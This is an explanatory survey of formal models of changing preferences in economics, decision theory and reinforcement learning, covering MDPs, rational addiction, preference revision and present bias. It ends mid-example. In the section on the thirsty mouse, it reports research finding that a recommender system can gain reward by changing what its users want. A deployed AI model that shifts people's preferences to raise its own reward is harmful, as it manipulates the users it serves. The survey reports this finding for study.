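# Formal models of agents whose preferences and goals change

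## What does it mean, formally, for an agent's goals to change?

In decision theory, economics and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a mouse, a company or a computer program. The usual model consists of a ranking of outcomes and a set of beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes. The beliefs respond to evidence while the ranking stays fixed. For many agents, a fixed ranking is a poor fit. Children outgrow their games, new parents come to care about different things, and an animal that has drunk its fill loses interest in water. Economists, philosophers and machine learning researchers have therefore built models in which the ranking can change. They don't all mean the same thing by such a change, and much of the difference lies in what each modeller counts as a goal and what each counts as part of the agent's situation.

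### Preferences, utility and reward

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". Preferences are complete if the agent can compare any two options, with ties allowed. They are transitive if an agent that likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, also likes x at least as much as z. As *Indecision Modeling* (2020) sets out, an agent that meets both conditions has a utility function u, which gives every option a number so that u(x) > u(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y.

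Under uncertainty the numbers do more work. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, give the standard formula for the expected utility of an act x:

u(x) = Σ p(s) · u₁(x(s))

Here s ranges over the possible states of the world, p(s) is the probability of each, and u₁(x(s)) is the utility of what the act brings about in that state. Suppose a woman assigns utility 3 to a picnic in the sun, 2 to an afternoon at the cinema and 0 to a picnic in the rain. If she thinks the chance of rain is 0.5, the picnic has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so she goes to the cinema. If the forecast improves and she lowers the chance of rain to 0.2, the picnic's expected utility rises to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and she chooses the picnic. She would also have chosen it if the forecast had stayed the same but her utility for a sunny picnic had risen from 3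 to 5, since 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Someone who sees only that she chose the picnic cannot tell whether her probabilities or her utilities changed.

The numbers have no meaning beyond the choices they produce. Multiplying all three by ten, or adding seven to each, would not change her choices. New numbers represent a new preference only if they change the ranking of some options, including gambles.

Agents that act again and again need a model with time in it, and the standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP). Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, write it as (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function r(s, a) scores each step, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the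 scores of later steps. The agent tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as it can:

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts for 0.81. Economists usually express this as a discount rate, here about 11% per step. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes each action in each state.

A good policy has to look past the score of the next step. The action-value Q(s, a) does so by adding the discounted value of the best that can follow:

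Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available in s′. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the utility function, which describes how an agent values outcomes, from the action-value function Q, which describes how it evaluates actions given what they may lead to. An agent acts on Q, which depends on more than reward, so its behaviour can change a great deal while its reward function stays the same.

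### Four changes that look alike from outside

Imagine an observer who sees someone choose one thing in spring and another in autumn. At least four different stories fit.

A person's choices may change because she has learned something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopper who buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well stop buying it, though she wants healthy teeth as much as ever. In MDP terms, her estimate of the transition probabilities P has changed while her reward function r has stayed the same.

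An agent's preferences between options can also change because its circumstances have changed, even if its goals have not. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) describes a person who prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train at twenty and prefers the train at ninety. On one reading, this person has always wanted whichever ride gives the most physical pleasure, but their body has aged. The state s is different, and the same reward function now favors the train.

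A third case is a driver on the way to work. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) point out that drivers shift between keeping their lane, overtaking and parking. A modeller can write a separate reward function for each of these, and each is a goal in the ordinary sense of something the driver is trying to do at that moment. But they all serve the objective of getting to work, which stays the same throughout the drive.

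The objective itself changes only in the fourth story. Someone grows tired of a favourite brand of mustard and starts to like another better (the example is again from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The change is in r, because she has learned nothing new about either brand, her circumstances are the same, and she doesn't want the mustard as a means to anything else.

We can tell these explanations apart by asking what would happen if someone undid the suspected cause. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* discusses the philosopher Richard Brandt's example of a rich man who grew up poor and still avoids luxuries. If he avoids them because he believes that spending will ruin him, seeing his accounts should end the aversion. But if the aversion has become a trait, he can agree that he has plenty of money and still dislike luxury. His shopping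 would be the same in both cases until someone showed him the accounts. The test is often impossible to run because some causes, such as the ninety-year-old's aging, can't be undone.

An agent's choices can vary even when its goals stay the same. Cailloux and Destercke quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's observation that people who face the same two options repeatedly often don't choose the same one every time, even with no systematic change in taste. Modellers commonly represent this with a Boltzmann policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s. If two actions have values 2 and 1, the agent takes the better one only about 73% of the time, and an observer can mistake a run of the worse action for a change of goal.

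Some changes are also hard to place in the four-way division. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues) argues that preferences can change when an agent discovers possibilities it had never considered, which a model that lists every outcome in advance cannot represent. Satiation is even harder to place. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) says that a person who declines breakfast because she has just eaten it should not generally count as having a new reward function. Yet the paper informally defines a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from that person now, and it concedes that such methods pick up hunger, moods and mistaken beliefs along with preferences. On that definition, what counts as a change of reward depends partly on how well the method can separate them.

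### The thirsty mouse

A mouse lives in a world with two places, a water spout and a nest. When it is thirsty, being at the spout is worth 1 and being at the nest is worth 0. When it has drunk enough, the values are reversed.

| | At the water | At the nest |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | 1 | 0 |
| Sated | 0 | 1 |

A modeller who records only where the mouse is finds that her data fit r(water) = 1 and r(nest) = 0 before the drink, and r(water) = 0 and r(nest) = 1 after it. No single function of place fits both periods, so in her model the reward function has changed. A colleague who also records thirst can use the whole table as one function, R(place, thirst). In his model the reward function stays the same, and the mouse moves from one row to the other.

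State augmentation replaces the state s with a pair (s, θ), where θ stands for the agent's need, mood or current goal, and replaces the family of reward functions r_θ(s, a) with one fixed function R(s, θ, a). The transition probabilities become P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), because an action can now change θ as well as s. Sometimes θ must include a record of the past. The Alignment Forum post *preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the example of someone who prefers oranges only after eating apples all week. A model of that person must include what they ate that week in its state.

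Carroll and colleagues prove that the move is always available in principle. Given any rule for scoring whole courses of events, one can include the full history in the state, give no reward until the last step, and then give the score as the reward. Whether an agent's reward function has changed therefore always depends on how its states are described, and some economists have taken this point as far as claiming that tastes never change. However, the proof starts from a scoring rule, so it doesn't settle whether that rule should follow the thirsty mouse's evaluation or the sated one's.

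The first drawback of augmentation is that it multiplies the number of states. Neuroscientists have studied thirsty mice in a labyrinth with 127 positions. Adding two levels of thirst turns 127 states into 254, while ten levels of thirst and ten of fatigue make 12,700. Adding history can increase the number even faster. Sheng and colleagues note that a state that holds two steps of history has 127² = 16,129 possible values, and a third step brings the number above two million. A planner that works from tables has to compute a value for each state.

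Making thirst part of the state has a second drawback, which is easier to overlook. Actions can then change thirst, and a planner will steer towards whichever need yields the most reward. Suppose that drinking while thirsty is now worth 2 and resting at the nest while sated is still worth 1, and that one drink quenches the thirst and one step spent sated brings it back. The mouse does best by alternating, for rewards of 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on, which at γ = 0.9 add up to about 15.3. If a second spout offers salted water that is just as rewarding to a thirsty mouse but leaves it thirsty, a planner that maximises R over place and thirst will correctly keep the mouse there for good, because 2, 2, 2 and so on add up to 20. Carroll and colleagues find the same incentive where θ belongs to a person and the planner is a recommender system, which can gain more reward by changing what the user wants.

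### What a model of changing goals has to specify

Anyone who models an agent with changing goals has to specify what changes. It can be the whole reward function, as when Zhu and colleagues let an animal switch among a fixed list of reward functions. It can also be just one part of the agent's preferences. In *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an agent gathers information about an option's attributes and later decides, and the weight it puts on one attribute may change between the two stages. The discount factor could also change, as in a person who becomes more patient with age. In each case, some part has to stay fixed so that the agent can be compared before and after the change. Economists and philosophers who argue over whether a taste has really changed are disagreeing about how much can stay fixed.

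A change can be smooth or abrupt. A smooth model mixes several reward functions with weights that drift:

r_t = w₁(t) · r_thirsty + w₂(t) · r_sated

Halfway through the drift, when both weights are 0.5, water and nest are worth 0.5 each and the mouse has no reason to prefer either. An abrupt model has no such halfway point, because the mouse is always in one row of the table or the other. Zhu and colleagues report that step-like switching describes their animals better than smooth variation does. People seem to show both patterns. Pettigrew gives the examples of some people's slow drift from the political left to the right as they age and the sudden change that comes with a serious diagnosis. The choice of model matters when inferring goals from behaviour, because an observer could hope to find the date of a change only if it was abrupt.

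Goal changes also differ in their cause, meaning whatever changes θ from one step to the next. If time alone changes θ, then θ′ depends only on θ and the clock. Time can also change a ranking without changing the agent's tastes, because the agent now compares the same two things from a later date. If experience changes θ, then θ′ also depends on the state or the history. Sheng and colleagues simulate an agent that runs into barriers on the way to its destination. Each hit adds 15 percentage points to the chance that it switches goals, so the chance is 60% after four hits, with a ceiling of 90%. The agent's own choices can also be the cause, as with Pettigrew's recruit, who joins the police knowing that officers tend to become more conformist. So can another party, such as a recommender system, in which case the transition probabilities for θ depend on that party's actions.

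When goals change simply with time, a model mainly needs to predict how. If an agent can alter its own goals, there is also the question of whether it would want to, and if someone else alters them, whether that influence was legitimate. The cause of the change also affects which preference ranking should serve as the standard afterwards. *Strategic Attribute Learning* suggests using the original utility function when the change comes from giving in to temptation, and the new one when it comes from illness or parenthood. That seems right for the clear cases, but many changes have causes of both kinds.

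Finally, agents differ in how well they foresee changes in their goals. The orange-eater may wrongly expect to want apples again tomorrow. The agent in *Strategic Attribute Learning* faces a change that occurs with probability p between 0 and 1. In Pettigrew's examples, the agent is nearly certain of the change. At one o'clock he wants five minutes on social media, and he knows that once he has logged on he will want thirty. A person deciding whether to adopt a child may be just as sure that she will come to value parenthood over the life she now prefers, and that this change will last. An agent with no foresight follows its current ranking, while one that foresees the change has to decide how much weight to give the later ranking when it chooses now.

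## How do economics and decision theory represent a change of preference?

The best-known economic account of changing tastes, Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), proposes that economists treat tastes as stable over time and much the same from person to person, and explain differences in behaviour by prices and incomes. Other economists, philosophers and computer scientists have built models in which an agent's preference ranking changes. Each of these models still holds something fixed, and its predictions come mostly from the fixed part.

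### Fixed tastes and growing experience

People acquire tastes, and a theory of fixed tastes has to explain this. The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a person hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain this by changing what enters the utility function. In their theory, people value "commodities" that they produce for themselves from market goods, time and skill. Music appreciation is one such commodity, and people value concert tickets and records as inputs to it. Nobody sells music appreciation, but it has a shadow price, which is what it costs a person to produce one more unit of it.

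The utility function U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else, never changes. A person produces M from listening time t and a stock of "music capital" S, which grows with past appreciation and with education. In the simplest case, M = S · t. Suppose an hour of a listener's time is worth $20. As a novice with S = 1, she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour, at a shadow price of $20. After some years of concerts, S has risen to 2, so an hour yields two units and the shadow price of each is $10. She now consumes more music appreciation because its price has fallen.

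The full price is a little lower than this, because listening today also builds capital that will save listening time later. Stigler and Becker subtract a term for that saving. The term shrinks towards zero as a person ages and has fewer years left to use the capital, so they expect people to invest extra hours in music when they are young.

Whether the listener also spends more hours on music depends on her elasticity of demand ε, roughly the percentage by which her consumption rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant and we ignore the investment term, her consumption M is proportional to S^ε. Her hours, M/S, are then proportional to S^(ε − 1), so they rise with experience only if ε is above 1. Experience has the opposite effect with heroin, which produces a commodity that Stigler and Becker call euphoria. Past use lowers the stock of "euphoric capital", so each later dose yields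 less euphoria.

| | Change in capital | Elasticity | Commodity consumed | Input used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | doubles | 2 | × 4 | hours × 2 |
| Music | doubles | 0.5 | × 1.41 | hours × 0.71 |
| Heroin | halves | 2 | × 0.25 | doses × 0.5 |
| Heroin | halves | 0.5 | × 0.71 | doses × 1.41 |

In the last row the addict takes 41% more heroin and gets 29% less euphoria. Stigler and Becker conclude that heroin is addictive because demand for it is insensitive to price, reversing the usual explanation. They predict that taxing a harmfully addictive good and imprisoning its dealers will do little to reduce addicts' use of it, but that similar measures would have a large effect on the use of a beneficially addictive good.

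*Demand*, a chapter on the economics of culture, cites Italian survey data in which people who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while non-musicians mostly listen to popular music. Music capital would explain this pattern, but it could also arise because people who already love music take up instruments.

In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) later used two stocks of capital. Personal capital comes from a person's own past experience, and social capital comes from the influence of other people. He applied them to advertising, peer pressure, addiction and habit.

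### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, put the stock directly into the utility function. At each moment a person's utility is u(y, c, S), where c is consumption of the possibly addictive good, y is consumption of everything else and S is the habit stock. In its basic form the stock follows

dS/dt = c − δS

so it grows with consumption and fades at rate δ. The person chooses a whole path of consumption to maximise the sum of utility over time, discounted at rate σ. For a harmful good the stock does two things. It makes another unit of c more valuable, which psychologists call reinforcement, and it makes any given level of consumption less satisfying, which they call tolerance.

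A small example shows how a fixed function produces a growing taste. Let

u = y + (10 + S)c − c² − S²

where y is the money left for other things, each unit of c costs 6, and a quarter of the stock survives from one period to the next, so that S′ = S/4 + c. The S² term is the accumulating harm. A consumer who ignores the future buys until the marginal utility of c, which is 10 + S − 2c, equals the price, and this gives c = 2 + S/2. Starting with no habit, she consumes 2, then 3, 3.75 and 4.31, and eventually levels off at 6. Her utility is then 28 lower in every period than if she had never started. A consumer who looks ahead with a discount factor of 0.9 starts at about 1.25 and levels off at about 1.54, where she is 2.7 better off per period than an abstainer. Both come to want more of the good than they did at first, and the function u is the same throughout.

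Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more of it later. For a quadratic utility function, and leaving aside any effect of the habit on earnings, this happens exactly when

(σ + 2δ) · u_cS > −u_SS

Here u_cS measures how much a larger stock raises the marginal utility of consumption, and −u_SS measures how fast the harm accelerates as the stock grows. Becker and Murphy call this condition adjacent complementarity. It is easier to meet when σ is high, so people who care less about the future are more prone to harmful addictions. These quantities depend on both the person and the good, so liquor or gambling can be addictive for one person and not for another.

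When the complementarity is strong enough, there is a tipping point. Suppose that half the stock survives each period and a person consumes c = S − 2, or nothing if S is below 2. At S = 4 she consumes 2 and the stock stays at 4. If she starts at 4.5, she consumes 2.5, then 2.75, then 3.13, and her consumption keeps rising. If she starts at 3.5, she consumes 1.5, 1.25, 0.88 and 0.31, and then stops. Two people with the same tastes and nearly the same history can therefore end up as an addict and an abstainer.

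Several of Becker and Murphy's predictions follow from tipping points. The theory implies that few people steadily consume small amounts of a highly addictive good, and that strong addictions end abruptly rather than gradually. Divorce or unemployment can push someone past the tipping point and leave an addiction that outlasts the stress. The theory also implies that addicts respond more to a permanent price rise than to a temporary one, because a permanent rise also lowers the future stock, which weakens later desire.

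The evidence is mixed. Becker and Murphy say that consumption of cigarettes and cocaine clusters at zero and at a sizeable level, while alcohol consumption is more continuous, which they attribute to alcohol not being addictive for many people. Smith and Tasnádi (2005), in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, reviewed the biomedical literature on how opiates act in the mammalian brain and concluded that it supports adjacent complementarity. This supports the habit stock but doesn't show that addicts plan. Someone who plans fully over a finite life has less reason to hold back as death approaches, because fewer years remain in which to suffer the harm, so consumption should be highest in old age. But smoking peaks in middle age and is least common among the elderly.

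### Can the fixed-taste view fit anything?

It is hard to see what evidence could count against Stigler and Becker's view if every apparent change of taste is really a change in some hidden stock. An article in Mises Daily, published by the free-market Mises Institute, argues that they have defined changes of taste out of existence by recording everything we would ordinarily call a change in taste as "consumption capital". It adds that the one thing people supposedly go on wanting could be given any name.

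This seems right as a criticism of the general thesis. A modeller can explain any sequence of choices by inventing a stock that moved at the right moments. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis can't be directly proved, and they ask readers to choose between the two views by their "comparative analytical productivities". They argue that explaining behaviour by a shift in tastes allows "endless degrees of freedom", while an economist who appeals to a shadow price has to respect the rule that people buy less of what becomes more expensive.

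Their reply works when the stock S obeys a definite rule. The equation S′ = S/4 + c rules out a habit that grows while the person abstains, and a modeller committed to it can't adjust S arbitrarily to protect the theory. But an economist who thinks that tastes really change can use the same equation and make identical predictions, because the stock is an instance of state augmentation.

Data can test the rule for the stock and how far ahead people look. If a government announces that cigarettes will cost more next year, a forward-looking smoker should cut down now, because smoking today would strengthen a craving that will cost more to satisfy later. A smoker who ignores the future should change nothing until the price rises. These predictions are the same whether we call S a stock or a taste. However, Becker and Murphy's concept of rationality allows σ to be arbitrarily large, so a smoker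 who ignores the announcement refutes their theory only if the modeller has limited σ beforehand.

The two descriptions do differ over welfare. *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (2009) notes that welfare economists need tastes to decide which social arrangements are permissible, as well as to explain choices. Stigler and Becker argue that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had prevented her from using it. That follows if one fixed function measures her whole life. If her taste has changed, an economist first has to decide whether to use the old taste or the new one. Carroll and colleagues note that state augmentation leaves this choice open. Many addicts also want help controlling themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are carrying out their own best plan.

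### Changing which properties count

Standard theory explains every change in what an agent prefers to do as the result of learning. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A model of non-informational preference change*, argue that experiences and psychological changes can alter preferences without supplying new information. In one of their examples, a poor person gradually becomes rich, stops caring about the features of options that matter to the poor and starts paying great attention to luxury, although she still knows everything about poverty that she knew before.

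In the version of the model that Dietrich and List (2010) present in *Where do preferences come from?*, every option has a set of properties. The agent's motivational state M is the set of properties that matter to it at the time. A weighing relation ranks sets of properties, and this relation stays the same when M changes. If M(x) is the set of properties in M that option x has, then

in state M, the agent prefers x to y exactly when the weighing relation ranks M(x) above M(y)

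Consider a woman with two job offers.

| | Well paid | Interesting | Near home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | yes | no | no |
| Museum | no | yes | yes |

Her weighing relation puts {interesting, near home} above {well paid}, and {well paid} above {interesting}. At first only pay and interest count for her, so the bank offers {well paid}, the museum offers {interesting}, and she prefers the bank. Some years later, being near home starts to count too. The bank still offers {well paid}, but the museum now offers {interesting, near home}, so she prefers the museum. She always knew where both employers were, so she has learned nothing, and her weighing relation has not changed.

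The model requires her to be indifferent between options that share all the properties that matter to her. If neither job were near home, her new concern about distance could not change her ranking of the two. If both were near home, she would compare {well paid, near home} with {interesting, near home}, and she could rank these in either order because the relation ranks whole sets. A modeller who thinks that shared properties should cancel out has to add that as an assumption.

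Testing these predictions requires evidence of what matters to a person besides the choice in question, perhaps from asking what she thought about. Otherwise, a modeller can explain almost any single reversal by naming a property that only one of the options has and supposing that it has just started to matter. This is a version of the objection to consumption capital. Dietrich and List support the model with a representation theorem and phenomena it can capture, rather than an experiment of their own. The relation between M and choice also doesn't predict when M will change.

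Other models do include such dynamics. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) lists several, including regime-switching models, in which the parameters that govern choice jump from one setting to another. It also lists reference-dependent models, in which people's expectations change what they count as a gain or a loss.

### Revising a ranking to fit a new comparison

Sometimes an agent gains one new preference and has to adjust the rest of its ranking to fit. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, treat this as a problem related to belief revision, the branch of logic about how to accept new information that contradicts existing beliefs while giving up as little as possible. (AGM stands for Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who founded the field.) Haret and Wallner assume that the agent has to accept the new preference, which might come from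 a moral commitment or from a user who tells a website to list one product above another.

Suppose that someone ranks a over b and b over c, and so, by transitivity, a over c. She now accepts that c is better than a. If she simply adds this to her ranking, she gets a cycle, with a over b, b over c and c over a. She has to give up at least one of her two original comparisons:

- If she keeps "b over c", the new ranking is b, c, a.
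- If she keeps "a over b", the new ranking is c, a, b.
- If she keeps neither, all that remains is "c over a", and b has no place in the ranking.

Nothing in the original ranking or the new input favours one of these. Haret and Wallner add a second ranking, which orders the comparisons themselves by how much they matter to her. If "a over b" matters more than "b over c", her new ranking is c, a, b. If it matters less, her new ranking is b, c, a. If the two comparisons tie, she drops both.

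For longer lists, the procedure starts with the new input and adds every old comparison that isn't part of a conflict. It then goes through the contested comparisons from most to least important, adding each one that doesn't create a cycle. Equally important comparisons are added together or not at all. Suppose the original list is a, b, c, d and the input is again "c over a". The procedure keeps "c over d" because it isn't part of a conflict. If "a over b" is more important than "b over c", the result is c, a, b, d.

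Haret and Wallner also list conditions that any sensible revision should meet. The result must contain the new input, keep every uncontested comparison, and use only what the person stated outright before or has just accepted. In the three-item case, this excludes an agent who concludes only that c is better than both a and b, since neither the earlier statements nor the new input ranks c directly over b. The remaining conditions require choices to be coherent from one revision to the next. Haret and Wallner prove that anyone who meets all the conditions revises as if guided by a ranking of comparisons, and an observer can work out that ranking by watching which comparisons survive.

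The coherence conditions hold only for certain combinations of new inputs. Suppose an agent ranks four options in the order a, b, c, d, and the most important comparison to her is "a over b", followed by "b over c" and then "c over d". If the input is "d over a", she keeps the first two comparisons and gets d, a, b, c. If she must also accept "c over a", she cannot keep both "a over b" and "b over c", so she drops "b over c". This allows her to keep "c over d", and she ends with c, d, a, b. She has regained the least important comparison but lost a more important one. Haret and Wallner call inputs that cause this uncoordinated, and their theorems exclude them.

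The model makes the testable prediction that a person who gives up "b over c" to keep "a over b" in one revision, and "c over d" to keep "b over c" in another, will not go on to give up "a over b" to keep "c over d". Haret and Wallner's work is purely formal, and they don't test this. Their model also needs a ranking of comparisons for every ranking of items that the agent might come to hold, and they sketch only two simple rules for supplying one. Under the first rule, all comparisons tie, so the agent gives up every contested comparison whenever she can't keep all of them. The second favours comparisons nearer the top of the old list, which in the three-item case gives c, a, b.

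### Choosing one's own preferences

In the models above, the change either happens to the agent or is an input to the model. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021), a person chooses her preferences by adopting a worldview that shapes how she judges her experiences. When she evaluates future outcomes, she gives some weight to her current worldview and some to the one she expects to have. A trait called mindset flexibility determines these weights.

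In a problem that Bernheim and colleagues analyse in their online appendix, a worldview is a number α between 0 and 1. A person whose current worldview is α picks a new one, α′, to maximise

(1 − λ) · U(α′, z(α′)) + λ · U(α, z(α′))

where z(α′) is what she will do once she holds α′. The first term is how good that action will look to her later, and the second is how good it looks to her now. A low λ corresponds to a flexible mind.

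Let α be how much she values a career as against family life, so that pursuing a career is worth 10α to her and devoting herself to family is worth 6(1 − α). She currently has α = 0.2, which makes a career worth 2 and family life 4.8. If λ = 0.5, becoming a wholehearted careerist scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and becoming wholeheartedly devoted to family scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4.8 = 5.4. She therefore turns herself into a careerist, although she now prefers family life, because a committed careerist gets more out of her career than a committed parent gets out of family. If she is less flexible, with λ = 0.8, the scores are 3.6 and 5.04, and she becomes more devoted to family life, which she already prefers.

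The best worldview in this example is always at one of the extremes. If she is going to pursue a career anyway, she gains by valuing it as much as possible, and the same is true of family. Bernheim and colleagues prove that the best choice in their problem is also always 0 or 1, depending on whether the current α is below or above a threshold. With the numbers above and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.125, so two people who start with α at 0.12 and 0.13 end up at opposite extremes.

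The theory therefore predicts that small initial differences can grow into large ones, and that flexible people move towards the outlook that will be most rewarding to hold. It also sets in advance how much weight a person who foresees a change gives to her later self. Bernheim and colleagues offer the theory as a possible explanation for various phenomena that others had already observed, but this supports it less than a successful forecast would. A stricter test would be to measure people's flexibility first and then observe whose worldview changes.

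### Incomplete preferences that spread through a network

People often have no settled ranking to revise or replace. Kanwal and Tran review research on people valuing an option more after choosing it, and report that this happens most often when the initial preferences are weak or uncertain. *Network Preference Dynamics using Lattice Theory* (Riess, Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues, 2023) models how people fill in incomplete rankings as they learn what their neighbours prefer. It avoids utility functions, which can't distinguish being indifferent between tea and coffee from never having compared them.

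In the lattice model, a person's preference is a set of comparisons of the form "x is at least as good as y", together with everything that follows from them by transitivity. Two people's preferences can combine in two ways:

- The meet contains only the comparisons that both people make.
- The join contains the comparisons that either person makes, plus whatever follows from them.

A lattice is an ordered collection in which any two members have a meet and a join. If Ann thinks a is at least as good as b, and Ben thinks b is at least as good as c, the meet of their preferences contains no comparisons, and the join ranks a, b, c in that order. If Ann thinks tea is at least as good as coffee and Ben thinks the reverse, the join contains both comparisons, which means indifference between the two drinks.

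Each person in the network has a threshold r. She picks up a comparison if at least r of her neighbours share it, and she also accepts what follows from the comparisons she has picked up. Suppose r is 2. Two of Dana's neighbours hold that a is at least as good as b, and two others hold that b is at least as good as c. Dana concludes that a is at least as good as c, although none of the four has compared a with c. With r = 3 she would have learned nothing. Each person then combines what she has picked up with her own preference. The join can only add comparisons to her preference, and the meet can only remove them, which Riess and colleagues liken to confirmation bias.

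Riess and colleagues prove that stable states, in which nobody's preference changes any more, exist for a wide class of such rules. They also prove that if people only add comparisons and the number of options is finite, the network reaches a stable state in finite time, because the possible additions run out. For example, five options give 20 ordered pairs to compare, so 20 people can make at most 400 additions in total.

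So far, the model has been tested only in simulations. Riess and colleagues ran 20 simulated agents with five options, random initial preferences and random thresholds, and had all of them use the join. In every run the preferences stopped changing, as the theorem requires. Total disagreement between neighbours never fell, and they suggest that the dynamics make disagreements more pronounced. But their measure counts the pairs for which one agent holds "x is at least as good as y" while a neighbour holds the reverse, and agents using the join only add comparisons, so they can never lower that count. The measure also counts two neighbours who are both indifferent between tea and coffee as disagreeing about them. Under the join, someone who starts out preferring tea can become indifferent but can never come to prefer coffee. A test on people whose preferences reverse would therefore need one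 of the paper's other update rules, such as the one under which agents drop their own ranking and adopt their neighbours'.

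## How should an agent plan when it expects its preferences to change?

Someone who expects her preferences to change can make the plan she likes best now and trust herself to follow it. She can also arrange things so that she has to follow it, or choose a different plan that her later self will be willing to carry out. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) shows when a person needs to choose between these strategies.

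### Present bias

Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock of goods to use up over a period of time. At time τ she prefers whichever plan gives the highest value of

Φ_τ = Σ λ(t − τ) · u(c_t)

where c_t is what she consumes at time t, u is the satisfaction it gives her, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away t is. (Strotz uses an integral in place of the sum.) The function λ never changes, but the distances do. Strotz gives the example of looking forward to champagne on 26 September. If he cares about that date because it is his birthday, the reason is as strong in March as in August. If its weight depends on how soon it is, the champagne will matter more to him as September approaches.

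An agent is dynamically inconsistent if its later self will not carry out the plan that its earlier self ranks best, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz proves that his consumer is sure to avoid this only if she discounts at a constant rate, so that the weight on a reward t periods away is λ(t) = k^t for some number k. For example, suppose an agent with k = 0.9 must choose between a reward of 6 at time 1 and a reward of 10 at time 2. The rewards are worth 5.4 and 8.1 at time 0, and 6 and 9 at time 1, so the agent prefers the later reward at both times, by the same ratio of 1.5. Even a very impatient agent is consistent if its rate is constant. With k = 0.5, it prefers the earlier reward both at time 0, by 3 to 2.5, and at time 1, by 6 to 5.

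A present-biased agent gives extra weight to rewards available now. In the simplest case, every later reward counts half as much as an immediate one, regardless of the delay.

| Seen from | 6 at time 1 | 10 at time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Time 1 | 6 | 5 |

At time 0 she prefers to wait for the 10, but at time 1 she prefers to take the 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites psychological experiments suggesting that such reversals are common in people and other animals. It describes a person who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever she could contribute, prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence.

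What happens next depends on how well the agent knows herself:

- A naive agent plans to wait, because she assumes that she will still want to at time 1. When the time comes, she takes the 6.
- A sophisticated agent foresees this. If she has no way to bind herself, she also ends up with the 6, but she never counted on the 10.
- A precommitting agent is a sophisticated one who can remove the option of taking the 6. This raises the value of her prospects at time 0 from 3 to 5, so she would pay up to 2 at time 0 to do it. The naive agent would pay nothing, because she thinks she will wait anyway.

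Sophistication changes the outcome if the agent also has a choice at time 0. Suppose each agent is offered 4 at time 0 in place of the later rewards. The naive agent refuses because she expects to get 5 later, while the sophisticated agent accepts because she expects to get only 3.

Strotz found precommitment in many ordinary arrangements. People joined Christmas savings clubs that paid little interest, and he chose to receive his nine months' salary over twelve months, giving up interest he could have used. The US Army offered volunteers a furlough that started on the day they enlisted, which he thought would appeal to people who wanted the army's paternalism, but not right away.

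Foreseeing a change in preferences doesn't always alter what an agent does. Suppose a consumer has 120 to spend over three years. Her utility in each year is the logarithm of what she spends, and she always gives each later year half the weight of the current one. In the first year she plans to spend 60, 30 and 30. By the second year, the third counts for only half as much as the second, so she spends 40 of the remaining 60 and leaves 20. A sophisticated consumer foresees this, but with logarithmic utility her best first-year spending is still 60. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which sophisticated consumers and naive ones, who don't foresee the change, make the same choices, and those choices could also come from unchanging tastes. In this example, a consumer who always weighted the three years 3 : 2 : 1 would spend the same amounts,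 which makes it difficult to infer present bias from such choices.

### Backward induction as a game between selves

A sophisticated agent looks for the best plan among those she will actually follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning. She can find this plan by backward induction. She starts with the last decision, works out what she will want at that point and rules out the other options. She then moves back one decision and does the same, until she reaches the present. Economists usually interpret this as a game in which each of a person's successive selves is a separate player who controls one move. But Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, shows that consistent planning can be described entirely by one person's preferences over decision trees, without treating the selves as separate people.

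A self that correctly predicts the next self can do worse than one that doesn't. Suppose the earlier example also offers a reward of 17 at time 3, and the agent can take only one of the three rewards.

| Seen from | 6 at time 1 | 10 at time 2 | 17 at time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 3 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Time 1 | 6 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Time 2 | gone | 10 | 8.5 |
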